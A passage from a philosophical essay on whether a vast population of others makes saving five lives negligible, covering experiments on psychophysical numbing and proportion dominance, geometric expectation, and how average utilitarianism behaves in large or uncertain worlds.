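The dispute has little bearing on what anyone should do. Hughes also thinks that power is valuable only as a means, and that most of what we care about does not require control over distant galaxies. The rest of the universe is background for the rescuer because she has no power over it. This lack of power limits which choices she has, but does not reduce what is at stake in them.

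An example from Kahane shows how importance differs from a reason to act. Kahane says that Ben Jonson would have been more important in English culture if Shakespeare had died very young, even if Jonson's influence had been the same. But Jonson's plays would have been no better. Likewise, if a distant disaster killed half of the 10^20 others, the share of the world's welfare at stake in the rescue would roughly double, but the rescuer would have no more reason to go.

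So if "negligible" means "unimportant on the cosmic scale", Kahane can accept the first three premises of the argument in a crowded universe, but the fourth is false. Kahane adds that something unimportant in this sense can still make a small difference to the value of the universe. The rescue also makes a large difference to the five people.

### Background and alternatives

The idea that attention should go to what is most significant is still partly right. People have limited time, money and attention, so they can be right to neglect something valuable when they could do something better. A historian with a thousand pages for the history of the universe should leave out the five people, because a page about them leaves one less for something else. The rescuer faces no such trade-off, because helping the five takes no help away from the other 10^20 lives.

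Suppose she has one boat and time for one trip, and that each life she saves and each life elsewhere counts as one unit of value. In the first and third rows below, the rest of the world is empty.

| What she learns | Value if she saves the five | Value of the best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one else exists | 5 | 0 (stay at home) | +5 |
| 10^20 people live out of reach | 10^20 + 5 | 10^20 (stay at home) | +5 |
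| The boat could save 12 other people instead | 5 | 12 (save the 12) | −7 |

The 12 people change her decision because they give her a better option, which the 10^20 do not. The five are still worth saving, so if another boat reaches the 12 first, she should go back to her original plan.

One person may be able to relieve suffering that is only background to another person's choices. Kahane quotes a letter that Walt Whitman wrote to his mother after a week of attending to wounded soldiers in the American Civil War, saying that "really nothing we call trouble seems worth talking about". Whitman could have used an hour spent on his own minor troubles to help a soldier, but someone with a toothache today cannot help those soldiers. Reading the letter may make the toothache easier to bear, but it is no reason to skip treatment.

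Even when a larger problem is within reach, its size matters only insofar as it affects how much a person's effort can achieve. Suppose the rescuer has four hours, and successive hours of work in her own town produce 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of value, or 10 in all. She then learns of a much larger problem elsewhere, where each hour would produce 2.5 units. She should spend two hours in her town and two on the larger problem, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 12. If an hour on the larger problem produced only half a unit, she should spend all four hours in her town, even if the larger problem affected a billion times as many people.

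A discovery about the size of the world can therefore change what she should do if it also shows her a better use of her time. Kahane points out that humans may one day explore the Milky Way, and that what we do now could affect whether they can. If an hour's work had a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion future people, it would save 1,000 people in expectation, and an agent who maximises the expected number of lives saved should choose it over rescuing five. If the work had no chance of affecting them, she should take the boat and rescue the five.

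## Experiments on benefits judged as proportions

In many experiments, people value saving a fixed number of lives less when more people are in danger. Psychologists call this psychophysical numbing, by analogy with the senses, since a candle's light is obvious in a dark room but barely noticeable in a bright one. Proportion dominance is the related tendency to judge a benefit by the share of a group it reaches, even when this means helping fewer people. The rescuer's feeling that saving five lives matters less in a larger world may come from these tendencies, so it matters how strong they are and whether people endorse them on reflection.

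### Refugee camps

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine being officials of a small country evaluating several programmes. Two of these would each supply clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each of the two with programmes to improve roads or create jobs at home, on a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The small-camp programme averaged 0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. Nearly all the students later said that the two programmes would save the same number of lives. When they were then asked where it was better to save lives, 44% chose the small camp, 14% chose the large one and 42% had no preference.

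In a second study, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive. It would meet 45% of the need for clean water in a camp of 11,000, but only 2% in a camp of 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. They would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59%. These figures leave out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

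The students marked down the large camps just as much when 93% of the need for clean water was already met as when only 5% was. This suggests that they weren't responding to practical risks in a large camp, such as a riot over scarce water or the people saved catching the disease again, since those risks would be greatest where hardly anyone had clean water.

The plane study has held up better than the first study. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated both with a total of 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Their two replications of the plane study found numbing again, but all three replications of the first study found the opposite, a preference for saving the smaller proportion. One possible reason is that numbing is more reliable when people see a percentage. The plane scenarios stated the percentage of need that the plane would meet, whereas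 the first study gave only the number saved and the size of the camp.

### Two deaths out of 4, 112 or 1,700

In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas, and Americans gave her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, asked why people do so much more for a known victim than for the same number of anonymous ones. They tested four explanations and found the most support for the idea that a known victim forms a group of one, so a rescue saves 100% of the group.

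In one experiment, 127 people evaluated two road-safety programmes. One would save 25 of the 50,000 people who died on American roads each year, and the other would save all 25 who died at a particular interchange. Of the 86 people who rated the programmes separately, 51% gave the interchange programme a higher rating and 15% a lower one. The other 41 people compared the programmes side by side, and 51% of them chose the interchange programme, 7% chose the national one, and 41% called the two equally important. Comparing the programmes directly therefore did not noticeably weaken the preference for the interchange programme.

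But someone could choose the interchange for good reasons. Eliminating every death in one place may sound more achievable than preventing 25 somewhere in the country. Fairness might also matter, because people who use a dangerous interchange may bear more than their share of risk.

A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, removed these reasons. Everyone read about barriers and an overpass that would prevent two pedestrian deaths a year at one intersection. Some read that these were 2 of the 4 deaths there, others that they were 2 of 112 in southwestern Pennsylvania, and others 2 of 1,700 in the whole state. Adjusted for how highly each person rated things in general, the average priority was 0.66, 0.19 and −0.25 respectively. The victims, the risks and the overpass were the same in every version, so tractability, fairness or remaining need cannot justify the difference.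 With about 40 people per group, however, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

This design changes only the total with which people compare the benefit, so it is close to the argument that a vast universe makes a rescue negligible. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that people can choose a comparison group of almost any size. They see no good reason to treat a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population differently from one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. But they allow that it may be reasonable to be more upset when a disease kills a whole family.

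### Saving a larger share but fewer people

Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, tested whether people would save fewer lives in order to save a larger proportion of those at risk. In one scenario, terrorists have released anthrax over two cities, and there is only enough antibiotic for one city. It would save 225 of the 300 people at risk in the first city or 230 of the 920 at risk in the second.

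In the first experiment, 44 students saw some scenarios of this kind with only one programme and others with both programmes side by side. When they saw one programme at a time, their average support on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.88 for programmes that saved a large proportion and 0.76 for those that saved a small one. When they saw both, 48% of their answers still favoured the programme that saved the larger proportion.

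Many of the students who favoured the larger proportion would probably not have defended doing so. After another 70 students had made their choices, Bartels asked them how much the number saved and the proportion saved should matter. Forty-nine said the number should matter more. For the cases where they had favoured the proportion most, students also tended to say that they had relied on the wrong consideration. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* reports that people who favour proportions score lower on several measures of deliberation, but only in cases where choosing the larger proportion means saving fewer people, such as 10 out of 10 instead of 11 out of 100.

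Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found a much weaker effect when people compared options side by side. In their third study, 165 students decided how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. They first considered three diseases on separate pages, and 65% of them demanded more lives for the deadlier diseases. Among these students, the median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. The students then ranked three treatments whose effects they could see together:

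| Deaths per year | Lives saved | Proportion saved |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10,000 | 67% |
| 160,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 290,000 | 20,000 | 7% |

More than 60% ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and about 16% ranked them by the proportion.

These results may differ because choosing the larger proportion meant giving up different numbers of lives. In the road-safety comparison it meant giving up none, and about half of the participants preferred the larger proportion. In the anthrax scenario it meant giving up 5 lives out of 230, and about half of the answers to problems of this type favoured the larger proportion. Ranking the diseases by proportion meant placing a treatment that saved 10,000 people above one that saved 20,000, and few students did so. The studies differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that many people choose by proportion when the numbers of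 lives saved are close and ignore proportion when they are far apart.

### The jacket and the calculator

The same tendency affects small purchases. In a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, a shopper is about to buy a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15, and learns that another branch, twenty minutes away, sells the calculator for $5 less. About 68% of respondents said they would make the trip. When the jacket cost $15 and the calculator $125, with the same $5 off the calculator, only 29% said they would. In both versions, the shopper spends $140 without the trip and $135 with it.

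Li and Feldman, in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, included this problem in a replication of 17 findings about how people keep track of money, with 1,007 American participants. They found support for 12 of the findings, mixed support for three and no support for two.

A commenter on the forum post *It's the same five dollars* defended the shopper, arguing that if a shop is a third cheaper on a calculator, it may be a third cheaper on other things too, so the trip could save far more than $5.

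One of Bartels's experiments rules out this explanation by keeping the shopper in a single store. The shopper has one coupon for a $100 jacket and another for a $20 calculator, and can use only one. Some students said how much the jacket coupon would need to save to be as attractive as $10 off the calculator. Ten dollars is worth the same in either case, but a common answer was $50, which is half the jacket's price, just as $10 is half the calculator's. Across the two versions of this problem, 32% of answers matched proportions, compared with 66% in a similar problem about saving hours on term papers.

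### Children whom nobody can help

The rescuer cannot help the other 10^20 lives, so the most relevant experiments are those in which the people left out cannot be helped. Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, asked 543 Americans to imagine donating to a child in need and to rate the "warm glow" they would feel, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 if they saw only that child, 50.8 if they also saw one child they could not help, and 47.1 if they also saw six such children. Participants were told that aid might not be available for the others, so they had no reason to think that a donation would do less for the child it reached.

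Västfjäll and colleagues found much the same pattern when each participant rated all the versions. In a smaller experiment, 48 students rated the case of a single child last, immediately after a case in which one child was helped and another was left out. They still expected to feel better about helping the child who appeared alone.

People could reach these ratings without thinking about proportions. In two further experiments, the researchers replaced the six unreachable children with other pictures. Six neutral shapes made no significant difference to the warm glow, but six unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark, reduced it. Rescuing a child is not a fraction of anything those pictures show, so a better explanation is that bad feelings about one thing mix with good feelings about another.

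The evidence that such feelings reduce giving is weaker. Only one of the experiments measured donations, using 94 Swedish students who each had 70 kronor. They offered an average of 26.5 kronor to a single named child, but 20.2 when the money would go to one of two children. They may have given less because they did not know which child would receive it. The experiments also showed participants at most six children who could not be helped, far fewer than 10^20.

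### Diminishing sensitivity and the range of outcomes

The standard explanation of psychophysical numbing is diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further death adds less to how bad a disaster seems. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived size of a war grew as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32. By this formula, a war with eight times as many deaths seems only about twice as large, and reducing a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 seems about eighteen times as valuable as reducing one from 99,000 to 98,000. Presenting the same casualties as deaths per day raised the exponent to 0.99 and almost eliminated the numbing.

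According to an article from the British Academy, diminishing sensitivity to deaths arises from the death tolls that people usually encounter. Most fatal events kill few people, so many familiar tolls fall between two small numbers and hardly any fall between two large ones. If this is right, people in countries with frequent mass deaths should react differently from people in Britain. More recently, *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* reported weaker brain responses to larger numbers of people in danger.

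In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, diminishing sensitivity applies to gains and losses measured from a reference point. The effect of background deaths therefore depends on which reference point a person uses. If they count every death in the world as a loss, they will see less value in preventing five as the total grows. But if they start from the deaths that will happen anyway, they see a gain of five lives, however many other deaths there are.

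Economists have developed another model, range-based relative thinking, from the psychologist Allen Parducci's work on how people judge magnitudes within a range. In this model, a person gives less weight to a fixed difference on some dimension when the available options vary more widely on it. For example, a buyer who has seen a tiny house and a mansion will pay less than they otherwise would for the larger of two medium-sized houses.

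Range adaptation is a similar idea about values that people or animals learn by experience. In its simplest form, the learner records each reward as a position between the lowest and highest rewards in its context:

relative value = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

This can lead to bad choices between options from different contexts. Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 10 cents in one context and from 0 to 100 cents in another. A button in the first context that pays 10 cents three quarters of the time has an average relative value of 0.75, while a button in the second that pays 100 cents a quarter of the time has an average relative value of 0.25. A learner who remembers only these relative values will choose the first button, although it pays 7.5 cents on average and the second pays 25. Such a learner does not intend to put the two contexts on a common scale, unlike philosophers who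 rescale moral theories to combine them.

The models make different predictions about the perceived size of a fixed difference between two options:

| Model | The same amount is added to every option | The range of options widens |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing sensitivity, counting from zero | Smaller | No change |
| Diminishing sensitivity, counting from what will happen anyway | No change | No change |
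| Range-based relative thinking | No change | Smaller |
| Range adaptation | No change once the learner has adjusted | Smaller |

The refugee-camp experiments do not clearly separate these explanations. A larger camp contains more people who will die whatever the official decides, but it may also lead participants to imagine a wider range of results, from saving nobody to saving everyone.

The rescuer's discovery adds the same 10^20 lives to both of her options, so the range models predict no change in how much the five lives seem to matter. These models could explain her feeling only if she were also comparing the rescue with saving all 10^20 lives, an option she doesn't have.

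## Ratios, products and averages

Judging a benefit by its share of the world need not lead to bad choices, as the comparison between saving five people and saving 12 showed. If one divides every gain x by a known positive number D that is the same under every option and in every possible state of the world, then

E[x/D] = E[x]/D,

so the option with the largest average share is also the option with the largest average amount. The two can come apart only when the denominator differs between states of the world or between options.

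Suppose someone does not know which of two equally likely worlds she lives in. The small world holds 10 units of value and the large one holds 1,000. She can press only one of two buttons. The red button adds 1 unit if the world is small and nothing if it is large. The blue button adds 5 units if the world is large and nothing if it is small.

| | Average amount gained | Average share gained |
|---|---|---|
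| Red button | ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 1/10 = 5% |
| Blue button | ½ × 5 = 2.5 | ½ × 5/1,000 = 0.25% |

The blue button is five times as good as the red one if she counts amounts, but only one twentieth as good if she counts shares. The two rules would disagree for any blue button that added more than 1 unit and less than 100. The disagreement disappears if she finds out which world she is in, because only one of the buttons does anything there. It also disappears if she divides every gain by the average size of the two worlds, 505, because the denominator is then the same in both.

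The denominator differed between options in Bartels's anthrax problem, where the programme that saved a larger share of those at risk saved fewer people.

### Geometric means

The geometric mean of two equally likely amounts is the square root of their product. If the probabilities are unequal, it is the product of the amounts, each raised to the power of its probability. Someone who ranks gambles by geometric mean will take 4 units for certain over an even chance of 1 or 9, because √(1 × 9) is 3. If 100 units are added to every outcome, the certain option is worth 104 and the gamble is worth √(101 × 109), or about 104.92, so the same person will prefer the gamble. The preference switches when the added amount passes 3.5 units.

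In *The Geometric Expectation* (2022), Scott Garrabrant points out that maximising the geometric mean is the same as maximising the expected logarithm. The logarithmic agent who changed her mind about saving 12 people was therefore ranking gambles by their geometric means. As her background grows, the geometric mean gets closer to the ordinary average, which is 105 for the gamble here. If two gambles have different expected totals, she chooses the one with the higher expected total once the world is large enough.

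When betting money, it can be sensible to take background wealth into account. A gambler who repeatedly bets a fraction of their wealth multiplies it by some factor each time, and the geometric mean of those factors determines how fast it grows in the long run. Kelly betting maximises this growth. One reader of Garrabrant's post considered a coin toss that pays either $0.01 or $100. The geometric mean of the prizes is $1, which seems far too low a value for the bet. But for someone who already has $1,000, the geometric mean of their final wealth is √(1,000.01 × 1,100), or $1,048.81, so the bet is worth nearly its average payout of $50. Another reader explained the difference by saying that "you maximize your bank account, not the addition to it". The bank account matters because the gambler can stake it on later bets, whereas the rescuer cannot stake the other 10^20 lives.

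Applying the geometric mean to von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities also makes the choice depend on an arbitrary constant. If the amounts of 4, 1 and 9 were utilities, adding 100 to every outcome would leave the preferences they represent unchanged, yet it would reverse the choice. The rule therefore lacks representation invariance as well as background independence. One reader suggested shifting a bounded utility function upwards until it is never negative. Another asked how far to shift it, since the best choice depends on the size of the shift.

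### Snow and schools

Ratios cause a similar problem for people who want to limit how badly a plan can turn out. For example, a town might have to choose between two snow-clearing contracts before it knows whether the winter will be mild or hard. Paying per storm would cost $1 million in a mild winter and $20 million in a hard one, while hiring a permanent crew would cost $3 million and $10 million respectively.

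One way to choose is to divide each contract's cost by the cost of the cheaper one in the same winter, and pick the contract whose worst ratio is lower. Another is to subtract instead of dividing, which gives the contract's regret, and pick the contract whose worst regret is lower. The table shows what happens if the costs also include the $100 million that the town will spend on schools under either contract.

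| Costs in $ millions | Mild winter | Hard winter | Worst ratio | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per storm | 1 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Permanent crew | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Pay per storm, plus schools | 101 | 120 | 1.09 | 10 |
| Permanent crew, plus schools | 103 | 110 | 1.02 | 2 |

The ratio rule favors paying per storm if the accountant leaves out the schools and hiring the crew if the accountant includes them. The regret rule favors hiring the crew either way. The school budget cancels from regret even if schools cost more to heat in a hard winter, because the subtraction takes place within each winter.

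The ratio rule is sensitive to the schools because it divides by the lowest possible cost in each winter, and these costs start out at 1 and 10. Adding 100 makes them 101 and 110. Dividing by such similar numbers hardly affects a ranking, so with a large common cost the ratio rule gives the same answer as regret.

Computer scientists meet the same difficulty when they grade algorithms that find good but imperfect solutions. In a network of points, some of them joined by lines, a vertex cover is a set of points that touches every line, and an independent set is a set of points with no lines between them. The points left over from a vertex cover always form an independent set, so finding a small cover is the same task as finding a large independent set. Suppose a network has 100 points, its smallest cover has 50, and an algorithm finds a cover with 98. That cover is 1.96 times the smallest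 possible size, while the independent set left over has 2 points, only 4% of the possible 50.

*On an approximation measure* proves that no grade calculated from only the value found and the best possible value can respect equivalences of this kind. Shifting and stretching the scale can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order, so a grade that ignored such changes would have to be the same for every imperfect solution. The remedy is to add a third number, such as the worst possible value. The worst cover contains all 100 points, so the algorithm has achieved (100 − 98)/(100 − 50), or 4%, of the possible improvement. For the independent set, the figure is (2 − 0)/(50 − 0), which is also 4%.

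### Nash's bargaining product

The mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems multiplies utilities, but a common background does not change the result, because the rule first subtracts what each person would get without an agreement. It then multiplies the two gains and selects the agreement with the larger product. Suppose one possible agreement would give Ann a utility of 2 and Bob 6, another would give Ann 5 and Bob 3, and both would get 0 without an agreement. The products are 2 × 6 = 12 and 5 × 3 = 15, so the rule selects the second agreement.

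If we add 100 to Ann's utility in every outcome, including disagreement, her gains are still 2 and 5, so the second agreement still wins. If we didn't subtract her disagreement utility of 100, the products would be 102 × 6 = 612 and 105 × 3 = 315, and the first agreement would win. The subtraction would not cancel a bonus that she receives only if she signs, because she wouldn't get that bonus if the talks failed.

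Garrabrant interprets Nash's rule as taking a geometric mean over the people one might turn out to be. Under this rule, tossing a coin can be better than choosing. If Ann and Bob both want one indivisible prize, giving it to either of them makes the product zero, while tossing a coin gives each of them half a prize in expectation, so the product is ¼. An agent who satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant accepts the preference for the coin toss and rejects the axioms.

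### Adding lives to a large world

Average utilitarianism divides total welfare by the number of people, so its denominator varies whenever the number of people does. Suppose N people will have lived whatever one does, with an average welfare of m. Adding one person with welfare w changes the average by

(Nm + w)/(N + 1) − m = (w − m)/(N + 1).

A new life at 60 raises the average by 1 point if there are 9 others with an average of 50, and by 0.1 if there are 99. The size of the effect depends on N, but whether it is good or bad depends only on whether w exceeds m. Parfit's Egyptology argument is an objection to this dependence on m. Adding n people with an average welfare of v changes the average by n(v − m)/(N + n).

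None of this affects the rescue itself. The five people exist whether or not the rescuer saves them, so the number of lives, T, is the same under every option. Saving them adds 250/T to the average, and saving 12 people would add 600/T. Because T is a common denominator, an average utilitarian who knows T should choose as a total utilitarian would. The two views can disagree only if T differs between options or is uncertain.

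Even when the options differ in how many people they add, a large background can remove the disagreement. If N is much larger than n, then N + n is almost the same as N, and adding the group changes the average by about n(v − m)/N. Apart from the constant N, this is the value of the group on a critical-level view with a threshold of m. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism converges with this critical-level view as the background grows, both in how it ranks any two additions and in how much better one is than the other. They also calculate how large the background must be. Suppose that group 1 has a people with a critical-level value of A, and group 2 has b people with a lower value of B. Average utilitarianism is certain to favour group 1 once

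N > (aB − bA)/(A − B).

For example, one could add either ten people at 3 or one person at 10 to a background with an average of 0. Adding the ten people has the larger critical-level value, 30 against 10, and the formula gives a threshold background size of (10 × 10 − 1 × 30)/(30 − 10) = 3.5. Adding the single person therefore raises the average more when the background has three people (10/4 against 30/13), but adding the ten raises it more when the background has four (30/14 against 10/5).

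In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and one can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, an average utilitarian must raise the existing people, because adding any number of people at 1.5 cannot bring the average up to 2. But if there are also 10^20 past animals with an average welfare of 0, creating ten billion new people raises the average by about 1.5 × 10^−10, while raising the existing people adds only about 1 × 10^−10. The average utilitarian should then create the new people, as a total utilitarian would.

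### Other views that converge

Some philosophers want extra people to add a lot of value when few exist and very little when many do. On the "variable value" views that Thomas Hurka introduced, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size that rises more and more slowly towards a ceiling. Tarsney and Thomas show that these views converge with the same critical-level view. They cannot say in general how large the background population must be, because the function could rise in an almost straight line up to an arbitrarily large population size before levelling off.

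Several kinds of egalitarian view converge with prioritarianism instead. On one of them, the value of a world is its total welfare minus a penalty. The penalty is the average gap in welfare between two people, multiplied by the number of people and by a constant. If the constant is ¼ and the 10^20 others all have a welfare of 50, each point of welfare that the rescuer gives someone below 50 counts as 1.5, because it narrows the gap between that person and almost everyone else. Each point above 50 counts as 0.5. Raising one person from 30 to 80 is therefore worth 20 × 1.5 + 30 × 0.5 = 45. The answer would be practically the same with 10^30 others at 50. Once there are enough others, an egalitarian rescuer needs to know how well off they are but not how many there are.

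Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism is an exception. It ranks people from worst off to best off, multiplies the welfare of the person in position k by β^k, where β is a number between 0 and 1, and adds up the results. If β is 0.99 and nobody else exists, adding one person at 98 and another at 1,000 is much better than adding two people at 99. But if there are others, all at 100, the person at 1,000 ranks after all of them, so the weight on that person's welfare shrinks as the number of others grows. Once there are about 1,135 others, adding the two people at 99 is better, because one point for the worse-off newcomer then outweighs 901 points for the better-off one. On this view, a larger world does make some large benefits negligible. Tarsney and Thomas think the view's consequences in large worlds are crazy.

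Convergence also leaves average utilitarians open to manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine average utilitarians in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, who can exchange messages but cannot otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with welfare close to zero and send proof of it. With that many animals in the background, the average utilitarians would have to behave almost exactly like total utilitarians. The Andromedans could not manipulate someone with a separable view this way. Tarsney and Thomas do not regard this as a strong objection, since nearly every agent is open to some form of exploitation.

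### The price of a lower extinction risk

These results matter most for choices that could affect how many people ever live. On an additive view, preventing human extinction may be enormously important because the future could contain so many people. Average utilitarianism seems to avoid this conclusion, since a huge future population then counts only through its effect on the average.

Tarsney and Thomas test this by asking how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would prevent future people from existing. They assume 10^10 people in the present generation with an average welfare of 1, 10^17 future people with an average of 2, and a 50% risk of catastrophe. The 10^17 figure assumes that ten billion people are alive at a time over the next billion years and that each lives for a century. They give the background an average welfare of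 0 and rank options by the expected value of the average. The last column of the table gives the sacrifice per person worth making per unit of risk removed, where one unit is a probability of 1.

| Background | Lives in total if catastrophe strikes | Lives in total if it does not | Sacrifice per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^10 | about 10^17 | 2 |
| 10^13 | about 10^13 | about 10^17 | 4,000 |
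| 10^20 | about 10^20 | about 1.001 × 10^20 | 20 million |

These rates apply to small changes in risk. To reduce the risk by one in a billion, each person should give up two billionths of a unit of welfare with no background. With a background of 10^20, each should give up 0.02 units, or 2% of their lifetime welfare. The critical-level view with a threshold of 0 gives a rate of 20 million whatever the background.

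The two middle columns explain the increase. With no background, if catastrophe strikes, the present generation are the only people who ever live. Any welfare they have given up then lowers the world's average by the full amount, so they should not give up much. With a background of 10^13, they are a thousandth of everyone who has lived, and the same sacrifice lowers the average a thousandth as much. With 10^20, the average's denominator, the total number of lives, is almost the same whether or not catastrophe strikes, so the average behaves like a sum.

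The smaller background counts only mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out. It weights them by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, for those who think a mouse should count for much less than a human. A weight of 1/50 for each mouse-like animal would leave a background of about 10^16. The larger figure rounds the estimate of 5 × 10^20 past vertebrates. It could also represent a thousand alien civilisations, each as populous as ours will be if it survives.

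The assumptions about welfare are more speculative than those about numbers. Tarsney and Thomas think that if the background consists mainly of small animals, most of which die young, its average welfare is plausibly near zero and may be slightly negative. If the background consists mainly of advanced alien civilisations, the average could be anything. If the background average were above 2, the future people in the example would lower the overall average, and with a background of 10^20 it would be better if they did not exist.

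Tarsney and Thomas credit Carl Shulman with sketching the argument in a 2014 blog post. Its conclusion is almost the reverse of the rescuer's worry. When average utilitarians discover that the world is larger than they thought, every choice affects the average less, but the present generation's sacrifices lose importance much faster than the survival of future people does.

### Repugnant additions

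Convergence weakens one of the main reasons for accepting average utilitarianism. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion is that, for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Total utilitarianism implies this, but average utilitarianism seems to avoid it, because average welfare is higher in the population with excellent lives.

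Budolfson and Spears (2022) point out in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that the average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only when nobody else exists. If there are already 10^20 lives at welfare level 0, adding ten billion people at 100 raises the average to about 10^−8, while adding ten trillion people at 1 raises it to about 10^−7. Adding the ten trillion is therefore better on the average view. They prove that variable-value views and many others have similar consequences, and infer that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion cannot be a requirement on a plausible theory.

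If the background is well off, average utilitarianism has a different unwelcome consequence. Suppose 10^20 people have an average welfare of 50. Adding ten people at 40 lowers the average by about 100/10^20, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only about 60/10^20. So according to average utilitarianism, it is better to create one person whose life is worse than nothing than ten people with good lives. Additive views with a positive threshold can also have this consequence, and additive views with a threshold of zero or below lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. But as Tarsney and Thomas note, each additive view has only one of the two problems, while average utilitarianism has either one depending on the background.

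Budolfson and Spears also argue that average utilitarians can have reason to want a larger future population, though people often assume otherwise. The average includes everyone who has already died, and most of them had harder lives than future people are likely to have. Suppose 100 past people had a welfare of 1, and 100 future people will have 10, for an average of 5.5. If there were instead 1,000 future people at 9, the average would be about 8.3, although every future person would be worse off than the 100 would have been.

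### Ava, who might be alone

So far we have assumed that the size of the background is known. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* (2021), Tarsney shows what can happen when it is uncertain. Solipsism is the hypothesis that only oneself exists and other people are imaginary. Nearly everyone thinks it is false, but few would give it a probability of exactly zero.

Ava is an average utilitarian who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. If solipsism is false, she thinks, 10^18 individuals have welfare. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units to each of 1,000 other people.

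| | Effect on the average if others exist | Effect if only Ava exists | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the others | 10^6/10^18 = 10^−12 | 0 | about 10^−12 |
| Help herself | 1/10^18 = 10^−18 | 1 | about 10^−9 |

Ava should help herself, because the expected effect is a thousand times larger, even though she is almost certain that helping the others would do a million times more good. This is the two-button problem with denominators of 1 and 10^18 instead of 10 and 1,000. A total utilitarian with the same beliefs would help the others.

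Ava should do the same as long as she gives solipsism a probability greater than about one in a trillion. Tarsney suggests that a reasonable probability lies between one in a billion and one in a hundred. People should allow at least a 10% chance that their ordinary picture of the world is fundamentally wrong, and should give at least a tenth of this to alternatives that someone has already thought of. That leaves at least 1% to divide among these. Solipsism is not wildly less plausible than the others, and there are not millions of them. In an informal social media survey, the median answer among those who gave a single figure was 1%.

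The rescuer would be in Ava's position if she were an average utilitarian with the same doubt. Saving the five adds 250 points of welfare, which raises an average over 10^20 lives by 2.5 × 10^−18. If going out in the boat would lower her own welfare by one point, the expected loss from the one-in-a-billion chance that she is alone would be 10^−9, which is 400 million times as large as that gain, so she should stay at home. If she had believed that there were only a million people, saving the five would have raised the average by 250/10^6 and she should have gone, so for her, discovering a larger world does remove the reason to help.

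Variable-value views reduce the problem but do not always remove it. Tarsney describes one on which a world with a very large population gets about a billion times the weight of a world with one person. On this view, Ava should help the others. But if there are 10^22 others and helping them would produce only 1,000 units in total, an agent with Ava's doubts should again help herself.

Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because it also arises with larger ones. Suppose an average utilitarian thinks there is a 99% chance that 10^50 individuals will eventually have lived, and a 1% chance that only 10^20 will have. A given benefit raises the average 10^30 times as much in the smaller world. Even after weighting by probability, the smaller world contributes about 10^28 times as much to the benefit's expected effect on the average, so she should base her decisions almost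 entirely on the possibility she considers unlikely.

Teruji Thomas has suggested dividing expected total welfare by expected population size. A small chance of being alone then hardly changes the denominator. But Tarsney shows that this rule can favour an option that is certain to turn out worse. In the table, a fair coin decides the outcome, and each cell gives the number of people and their welfare.

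| | Heads | Tails | Expected total ÷ expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 95/5 = 19 |
| Option 2 | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 60/5 = 12 |

Option 2 has the higher average on heads and on tails, but the rule favours option 1.

A forum post, *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, proposes changing Ava's probabilities instead. It relies on the self-indication assumption, under which people should reason as if they had been picked at random from everyone who might have existed. A hypothesis then becomes more probable in proportion to the number of people in it. Ava's probability for solipsism falls from 10^−9 to about 10^−27. The expected effect of helping herself becomes about 10^−18, and helping the others is a million times better, as it is for a total utilitarian. The number of people cancels because it multiplies the probability of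 the larger world and divides the effect of any benefit there.

The assumption has a well-known drawback. If two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, the assumption makes that theory a trillion times as probable before anyone does an experiment. One reader of the post also objected that the problem returns for anyone who is not certain of the assumption. If Ava thinks there is a 1% chance that her original probabilities were right, she should still give solipsism a probability of about 10^−11. Helping herself then has an expected effect of 10^−11, ten times that of helping the others.

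### Counting only the causal future

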